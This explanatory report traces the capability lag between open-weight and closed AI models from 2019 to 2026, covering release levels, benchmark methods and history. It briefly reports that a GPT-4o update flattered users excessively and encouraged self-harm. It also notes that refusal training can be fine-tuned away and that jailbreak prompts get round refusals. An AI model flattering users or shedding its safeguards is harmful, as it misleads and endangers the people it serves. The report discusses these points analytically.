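# How the performance gap between open and closed AI models has changed safety arguments, 2019 to 2026

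## Open weights, closed models and why the gap matters

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's product or interface. ChatGPT runs on closed models. The user types into a web page, and the model runs only on OpenAI's computers. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy and alter it.

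The best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at about three months in December 2026, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at four months on average since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates a lag of four to seven months for hacking skills. People rely heavily on this lag to argue both for and against publishing weights.

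### Weights, and the trouble with "open source"

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that runs it. During training, software adjusts the weights a little at a time, over huge amounts of text, until the model's outputs improve. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) puts the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026, at three trillion parameters. Anyone who has the file can run the model without asking permission. They can also change how it behaves by training it further on their own examples, which practitioners call fine-tuning.

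Many people call open-weight models "open source", a software term for source code under a licence that lets anyone use, inspect, change and redistribute it. Weights are the output of training rather than source code in that sense, and developers mostly keep the training code and data to themselves. Someone who downloads Meta's Llama can alter it but could not rebuild it. Llama's licence also restricts what users may do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives both facts as reasons not to count Llama as open source.

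Meta's more recent Muse Spark Open has the same problem. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, interprets its licence as requiring products to display the words "Built with Muse", companies earning more than $20 million a month to have a separate agreement, and everyone to accept a policy on permitted uses.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed non-binding labels for how open an AI model is. "Weights Available" means that people can download the model under a licence with restrictions. "Open Weights" requires an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code, and the training data unless sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The top label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires the training data without exception. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source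 software, helped draft the labels. It notes that the G7 accepts fewer reasons for withholding data than its own definition of open-source AI does.

Hardly any important models earn the higher labels. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, from the analyst firm RedMonk, applied the labels to a sample of 68 models. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as "Weights Available", 20 as "Open Weights" and none as open source. Some models do come with code and data, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2, but RedMonk left them out of its sample because they were not competitive.

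The difference between those two lower labels matters less for safety than for business, because someone planning a crime will not obey a licence. Bengio and colleagues therefore use "open-weight" for any model whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence terms.

### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of releases into six levels, from secrecy to full publication. The fourth level is access through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to a model.

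| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
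| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

The categories are rougher than they look in a table. Staged release describes timing, and a developer can combine it with any of the other levels. Sources also disagree about what belongs in the bottom row. Solaiman counts BLOOM as fully open, whereas Bengio and colleagues consider it one level less open because its licence limits use.

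A developer can also gate a release, giving access only to approved people. This works fairly well when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can revoke access later. It works badly for downloads, because an approved person can pass the file on. In 2022, Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but somebody leaked them within 12 days.

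Solaiman's general finding is that more openness makes outside auditing and research easier and control of risk harder. "Gradient" suggests a smooth slope, though, and for misuse there is a sharp drop between the API and the download. Down to the API row, the computation happens on machines that the developer controls. From the download row on, it happens wherever the user likes. (A closed model also stays closed only while its developer's security holds. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.)

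### What a developer gives up

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) draws this comparison and reports over three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models.

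Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant obstacle for casual users, but removal doesn't affect copies already on private disks. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, so companies that have built products on the old one may keep using it despite its flaws. A company that keeps its model closed can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone.

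Most of the protections around a closed model depend on requests passing through the developer's servers. Filters scan what users ask and what the model answers. The developer watches accounts for signs of misuse, may check who its customers are, and bans some of them. These protections do not apply when people run a model's weights on their own machines. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think such tools are very valuable, but users can leave the filter off.

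Refusal training does travel. Here the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will decline them too. But refusals that training put in, further training can take out. AISI describes the technique as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Casper and colleagues go further and hold that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so that the practical aim is to make the job costly. They also point to thousands of published text models that people have modified for exactly this purpose. (Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, at least in some fields.)

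Meta worked within these limits on Muse Spark Open. According to the documentation that Lambert quotes, Meta gave the open version extra safety training because it would have to work without the surrounding system of guardrails, and advised anyone deploying it to add their own. A well-meaning business will probably take that advice, but it won't restrain anyone else.

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. People find prompts that get round the models' refusals, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning defeats safeguards used closed developers' own fine-tuning services. But a closed developer can still repair the fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

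### What open weights are good for

The same loss of central control also produces substantial benefits, most clearly for research. Some safety researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model or what it can do after modification. AISI, which measures the dangers of these models, says that some of its own research depends on open weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas a closed model can change or disappear during a study. Bengio and colleagues add that someone is more likely to find a flaw when more people examine a model, though they do not claim this is guaranteed.

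Open weights also offer privacy, because a hospital that runs a model on its own computers need not send patients' records to anyone. This is harder with a large model. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes. The hospital would need a substantial server room or would have to rent one, and if it rented, it would lose some of the privacy. Much smaller open-weight models exist, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer with 30 billion parameters, but they are less capable.

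Local control matters even to organisations with no secrets. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo, it reported that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. Bengio and colleagues give examples of such customisation, including legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages that large developers serve badly. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than most universities and many governments can afford, but adapting a published model is far cheaper.

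Open weights also put pressure on prices and on the position of the few companies that can afford to build frontier models. When AISI ran models through long simulated cyberattacks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices, and DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the four in those simulations. Solaiman was less concerned about price than about power, arguing that if only a handful of rich companies can build and inspect such systems, their interests determine what the systems are for.

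In July 2026, 32 companies and industry bodies made the competitive case for open weights in a joint statement to American policymakers. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also argued that because attackers increasingly use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. The signatories included Nvidia, which sells the chips, Microsoft, which rents out the computers, and Meta and OpenAI, which publish some weights themselves, so they have a stake in the outcome. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The security argument is strongest for organisations that cannot get a closed model for security work or cannot let their data leave their own systems, and weaker for a bank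 that has a good contract with a closed provider.

### One lag, two conclusions

As of December 2026, the strongest closed models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Meta's closed model, *Muse Wonder* (2026), is close to theirs. Among open-weight developers, Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, leads a group of Chinese developers that includes Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Amazon has the best American open-weight model, and Meta, the start-up Reflection and France's Mistral also compete. Some companies release both open and closed models. Meta, for example, published Muse Spark Open within days of announcing Muse Wonder.

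Suppose one of these companies has a model that can do what the best closed model first did four months ago, and must decide whether to publish the weights. Someone in favour may argue that the release adds little, because anyone who wanted the capability could have bought access to it during those four months. Someone against may argue that the capability has so far been available only through monitored accounts, and that four months is not much time for the people who protect hospitals and power grids to prepare for its arrival without safeguards.

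Both arguments start from the lag between closed and open models, and both get stronger as it shortens. With a lag of one week, a new open model would offer almost nothing that closed models didn't already, and defenders would have had almost no warning. The arguments are compatible because one concerns how much a single release changes, while the other concerns how long the world has between a capability's first appearance and its spread beyond anyone's control. But a company has to make a single decision about release, and a short lag is a reason both for and against it.

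Each argument also depends on something other than the lag. A closed provider can monitor an account and close it, so an account is far less useful to someone planning harm than a copy of the weights. The "anyone could have had it" argument treats the two as equal. It is stronger when another open-weight model can already do the same things, but the distance to the best closed model does not establish whether one can. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk, even if each adds an acceptable amount.

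The argument from preparation depends on defenders being able to use the time. AISI describes the lag as a window for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems. Defenders without that access gain much less from a long lag, and the open-weight release may be the first tool of comparable strength they can use.

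## How the lag is measured

To calculate the lag, choose a score *s* on a test and subtract one date from another:

lag(*s*) = first date an open-weight model scores at least *s* − first date a closed model scored at least *s*

Raschka applies this to the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind at release. Nobody had published stronger weights by 3 December, so the lag, still counted from 1 September, had grown to 93 days although neither model had changed. It grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

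People use "lag" for both the delay at release and the average delay over all days, which makes studies harder to compare. If a new best open-weight model came out every two months, always 64 days behind closed models, the delay would be 64 days at release but about 94 days when averaged over all days.

The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open model on a single day. On 3 December it was 31 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading the closed models at 368 and the best open model at 337. A stronger closed model widens the score gap on the day it appears but does not change the lag.

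Small differences in score can make large differences in lag because the closed frontier rises in steps. Amazon's Ergo scores 323, only 14 points below Kimi, but its match is an older model, Claude Fable 5. That put Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December, nearly three months further back than Kimi. If Ergo had scored just above Fable 5, its match would have been a later closed model and its lag would have been shorter.

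The lag at a given level can be measured only after an open-weight model reaches that level. No open-weight model has reached 368, so the lag there is still unknown, and Kimi's 64 days are at best a hint of it.

### One scale for many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), most benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months because the best models come close to full marks. Tracking the lag for longer requires combining several benchmarks.

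Simply averaging the current tests creates a new problem because the tests change. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index. Version 4.1.1, from August 2026, combines nine tests, but only four of them have a counterpart in version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis's *AI Trends* describes. Scores from the two versions are therefore hard to compare, so Raschka used the Progress Index instead.

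The Progress Index relies on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple form of it. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models can then share a scale even if they never took the same test, provided other models' results link the tests.

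CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. It scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. But the method gives each model a single score for all kinds of task. If open-weight models are strong at coding and weak elsewhere, their scores depend on how much coding the tests contain.

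### Three to six months on general indexes

Epoch AI's version of this scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 Epoch AI plotted one line for the best closed models since January 2023 and another for the best open-weight models, then averaged the distance between them along the time axis. On average, open-weight models were 3.5 months behind and scored seven points lower. The 90% confidence interval for the lag ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Because the scores contain error, Epoch treated an open-weight model as having caught up when the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, therefore counted as level with GPT-4, which had 126.

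In May 2026, Epoch AI reported a score gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models, and an average lag of four months since January. To calculate the lag for each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. The closed model counted as significantly better if the open-weight model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the resamples.

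This rule is generous, because a model that is very probably weaker can still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the estimated lag rose from four months to six. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months is well inside the earlier estimate's confidence interval and the two estimates used different procedures.

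ECI points have no natural meaning, but Epoch AI offers a rough conversion. When the index launched, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. By that conversion, eight points correspond to a time horizon about three times as long.

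Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data directly to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as open models can. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, which would put its open-weight counterpart at about seven. Neither horizon is a sharp limit, since a model often fails at shorter tasks and sometimes succeeds at longer ones.

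Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months and Epoch AI's estimate of four months only partly confirm each other, because both draw on METR's time horizons, which Epoch AI includes in the ECI.

### Public and private tests

Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and can train a model on them or on close imitations, deliberately or by accident. Owners of private benchmarks withhold the questions, and open-weight models do noticeably worse on these benchmarks.

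Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed closed models by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the private ones. The lag is measured from when a closed model first crosses a threshold, usually set every five percentage points, to when an open-weight model crosses the same one.

CAISI found a larger difference for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own selection it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick them to embarrass DeepSeek. Some of its scores were:

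| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

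The obvious explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public tests. Difficulty could also explain some of it, because scores can't differ much on a benchmark where every model gets 90% or more. DeepSeek's model also did badly on a hard hacking test that CAISI built from existing challenges on a teaching platform, presumably not because the test was secret.

Other estimates show the same split. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) matched models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, while CAISI estimated eight months. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4 on that index, which put it 3.4 months behind. In July CAISI judged the same model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

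Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American closed ones do, but thinks it naive to attribute their success to that. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that benchmark rankings directly affect Zhipu's share price, which gives the company a motive to focus on them. It also describes a milder form of tuning, common across the industry, in which companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. A model trained this way can gain real ability and still look better on the benchmark than in general use.

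Private tests can make open-weight models look worse than they are. To keep the questions secret, an evaluator may avoid the developer's own service and run the model through another company, whose set-up may be faulty. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented hardware and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score. Private-test estimates made without such a check may somewhat overstate the lag.

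### Closed models that the public cannot use

All these counts start when a closed model becomes public, but its developer had it earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model. The paper estimates a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, on the assumption that Anthropic finished training the closely related Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026.

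Open-weight developers wait too, though often less. Interconnects thinks that Zhipu probably releases its models within days. To compare the dates on which developers first had a capability, one has to correct for both delays:

lag between developers = public lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5 at release. Adding 114 days gives 289, or about nine and a half months, minus however long Amazon held Ergo back. This figure is rough because the mid-February date is a guess, but it is far from the 175 days in the public count.

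Sometimes a model stays private for so long that the public count misses an advance. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimates that the preview version, which only selected organisations could use, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability.

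Public release dates are suitable for measuring what an open-weight release newly puts within reach, because ordinary users and ordinary criminals have no access to unreleased models. But they always make the lag look too short when the question is how long ago someone knew that a capability was possible. Longer delays before release at closed companies cannot easily explain a recent fall in the lag, however, since the delay for GPT-4 was nearly twice that for Fable 5.

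### Scores and real use

Benchmarks sometimes predict how useful a model is. Staff at CMS, a particle-physics experiment, tested an AI assistant for their operations with several models. *Archi* (2026) reports that the best open-weight version, which used one of Alibaba's Qwen models, fell short of GPT-5.5 but matched GPT-5.3, which was about four months old. A human panel found its answers correct and useful on average. The test covered one task at one laboratory, but the lag is close to Epoch's.

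In other cases, the scores overstate how well open-weight models perform in practice. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Lambert finds open-weight models less robust in long sessions, where he has to restart them more often. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens (words or parts of words). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

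The widest gap Mozilla lists is in professional work graded by experts, where Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a lead of that size means winning about 63% of comparisons. Lambert expects open-weight models to have trouble keeping up in fields like law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is more private than it is for coding, though he concedes there is very little evidence so far.

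The test set-up can matter as much as the model. An agent needs a harness, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out a task in steps. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compared seven models, six of them in the same harness. Kimi K2.6 scored close to zero in that harness, so the researchers ran it in a different one. If they had reported the first score, the lag might have looked enormous.

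The choice of metric can also change whether open or closed models rank higher. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a benchmark of cyber-defence work with new metrics. On one stage, the median open-weight model scored 0.63 under both the old and new metrics, while the median closed model rose from 0.43 to 0.70. The best models of each kind were within 0.04 of each other on every metric, too close to rank. When the top models score this closely, a measured lag of several months can depend on the choice of metric.

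### What it takes to run the weights

The lag measures the time until people could download a capability, which is earlier than when most of them could run it. Tunguz (2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly larger. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on a single server was ten index points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) was 23 points below.

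The lag is longer for someone with one GPU than for someone with a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models that fit on consumer GPUs matched frontier performance within a year. The difference between the two lags can shrink when smaller models perform as well as larger ones. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, for example, competes with Kimi K3 at about a quarter of the size.

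Renting a model from a hosting company avoids the hardware problem. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a cost of $0.44 per task for GLM-5.3 and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, which scored higher. Open-weight models are not always cheaper. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark.

### Growing or shrinking?

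The studies disagree even about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In the stopwatch count over 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. yaroslavvb finds that the lag was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, less than four weeks before R1, and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months.

Part of the disagreement arises because yaroslavvb scored every model, old and new, on a 2026 version of the Intelligence Index. He warns that models from 2023 score so low on it that their order is noisy, and the problem probably extends into 2024. On that index, V3 matches Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. In Epoch's October 2025 ECI scores, V3 is well above Claude 3 Opus, 132 points to 127. The first closed models at V3's level there were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, from September 2024, which would make its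 lag about three and a half months. Cloutier and colleagues used tests from V3's own time and found it about level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

Because the three estimates of V3's lag differ so much, the 9.8-month peak looks at least partly like an effect of measuring old models with new tests. If V3's true lag was nearer to four months, most of the later fall in the lag disappears.

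The rest comes from the choice of skills to test. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, calculated the lag on each of 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. It fell from 15 months to one or two in coding but rose moderately on most of the other benchmarks, and the average stayed flat at just under five months. An index with a lot of coding will therefore show open-weight models catching up, while one with many visual or abstract puzzles may not. For example, open-weight models were still about seven months behind in September 2026 on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

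WeirdML, a private test, gives models unfamiliar machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that 11 months after OpenAI's o1 advanced the top score on WeirdML, no open-weight model had matched it. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) also finds a widening gap, but measures it in scores rather than time. On Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the lead of closed models grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. The March 2026 lead is about 50 Elo points, enough to win roughly 57% of votes.

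Cloutier and colleagues divide the period into eras, each with its own benchmarks, instead of using a single trend line. They measure how long open-weight models took to catch the first leading closed model of each era. In the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, this took eight and a half months. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era, but a trend based on three eras is fragile. It also depends on which model starts the agent era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests, and open-weight models needed six months to pass it. If the agent era starts with GPT-5.2, the time falls by less than a third from the previous era.

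There is good evidence that open-weight models have narrowed the gap in coding considerably, but it does not establish whether the general lag has shrunk or grown.

Dborin's article is also a useful warning about forecasts. In June 2026 he drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and extended it to zero, at about 3 December 2026. He did not believe the result, and his doubt about relying on one index led him to check the other 18 benchmarks. When 3 December came, Raschka found the best open-weight model still 93 days behind, though on a different index, the Progress Index.

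Mozilla's figures can be misread in the same way. They show the time horizon doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up about eleven months after September 2026. But a straight line fitted to a few uneven releases cannot show whether the rates will hold, because that depends on what made the lag change.

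## Why the lag shrank and grew, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and published the largest version that November, after outsiders had built a copy. It never published the weights of GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. Anyone who wanted an open equivalent had to wait for another developer to build one and publish its weights.

Open models took 23 months to match GPT-3, according to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities. The model that matched it was OPT-175B, which Meta built as a deliberate replica. *OPT* (2022) describes the two as comparable, but people had to apply to Meta for the weights. In November 2022 Cottier was still 90% confident that no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and available for anyone to download immediately. If he was right, the wait by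 that stricter test had already passed 29 months.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3, but did not publish its weights. Rethink Priorities counted nine GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B, none with widely available weights. So for much of the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, several developers could build such a model but were unwilling to publish its weights.

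### GPT-4 and the Llama models

Meta became the main publisher of strong open-weight models with its Llama series, which began in early 2023 with a model whose weights leaked. Llama 2 followed that summer but was far behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring 40 to its 76 on the composite of four tests that Cloutier and colleagues use for this period.

Researchers disagree about which closed model Llama 3.1 405B caught up with in July 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 report on open models, which Cottier led, matched it with the original GPT-4, a lag of about 16 months, as TIME reported. Cloutier and colleagues matched it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that OpenAI had released two weeks before GPT-4, so their lag is about 17 months. Their scores suggest that this is too long. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 86 to 76, so an open-weight model outside their selection may well have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo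 earlier. Epoch AI's 16-month figure may also be too long, because its newer index counts DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, as level with GPT-4, which would make the lag 14 months.

In October 2024 *The State of AI Report 2024*, an annual industry review, said the gap between open and proprietary models "appears to be no more". A month later Epoch AI put the lag at about a year. Both judgements are defensible, because closed models had barely improved since GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter, so open-weight developers nearly closed the score gap even though they had reached GPT-4's level more than a year late. By December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

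### Reasoning models and agents

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the full o1, released that December, beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on the science test GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems.

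DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, less than seven weeks after o1. *How far behind are open models?* counts R1 as matching o1-preview, a lag of 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues do not, because R1 fell 12 points short on their composite. They count the lag as closed only when DeepSeek updated R1 in late May, after eight and a half months. They add that nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work. The best-known catch-up in the record therefore took either about four months or more than eight, depending on whether a model 12 points behind counts as a match.

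After R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 moved the closed frontier ahead again, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick disappointed. The next big change came in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 made long tasks with tools reliable enough for daily work. The open model Kimi K2.6 passed it in under five months.

Moonshot announced the much larger Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to report, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) notes that the 35 included no tests of hacking or long texts and no serious mathematics. It calculates that K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight. On a preliminary ECI score, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The ECI figure is the better guide to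 general ability, since K3 was also behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

| Closed model | Open-weight match | Months | Why the match is disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) | 23 | People had to apply for the weights |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 17 | Llama was well above the target |
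| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 | 14 if DeepSeek-V2 counts |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 7 | Other tests match V3 with other models |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 4 | 8.5 if only the May update counts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 5 | GPT-5.2 took 6 months to match |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5 | 1.5 on an index with more coding |
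| Best closed models at hacking | GLM-5.3 (2026) | 6–7 | Covers hacking only |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. GLM-5.3 would look closer to the frontier on a coding test.

The table shows a large fall between 2022 and early 2025 and no clear direction since. Cloutier and colleagues' finding that catch-up time halves with each era also looks less impressive next to another of their figures. The leading closed companies released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Divide the catch-up times by those intervals, and open-weight developers needed 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 closed releases to catch up. By that measure they have not gained on the closed companies at all, and both sides have simply sped up. (A release in 2026 may be a smaller step than one in 2023, so the comparison is rough.)

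### Computing power

Rethink Priorities found that access to computing power was the main obstacle for developers who wanted a model like GPT-3, followed by engineering skill. It estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million, and that computing for the whole project, including failed attempts and trials, cost $49 million. The figures for OPT-175B were $1.7 million and $6 million.

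Meta paid so much less mostly because it started later. Its Nvidia A100 chips were up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI had used, and the necessary software had become public. Rethink Priorities estimated that a better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022, would have cut the cost of a GPT-3 equivalent by about another two thirds. Followers get this kind of discount, which explains why open equivalents eventually appear, but those in a hurry get less of it. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took roughly twice the computation rumoured for GPT-4.

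Reasoning models weakened the link between computing power and the lag. The advance in o1 came from how OpenAI trained the model and let it reason before answering, rather than from a larger model, so DeepSeek could follow it without first building a model much larger than V3. Closed companies have since kept a large advantage in computing power for training and research. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert is surprised that this advantage did not widen their lead from the second half of 2025 onwards.

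Model size may soon matter more again. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than the reported 1.8 trillion of the original GPT-4, but Claude Mythos is rumoured to have ten trillion. If that rumour is right and size accounts for much of Mythos's ability, open-weight developers will need far more chips to match it than they needed to match o1.

### Published methods

Knowing that something works can save a competitor more time than having the code. Rethink Priorities judged that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but did not know that such a model would be useful or that making it bigger would improve it predictably. They learned both from OpenAI's papers. Rethink Priorities estimates that without those papers, anyone else would have taken six months to make either discovery, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. Publishing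 the training code as well would have saved Meta only about two weeks on OPT-175B.

Developers could therefore lengthen the lag by withholding results, and some did. By the same study's estimates, OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine months. Both delays seem to have been partly intended to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

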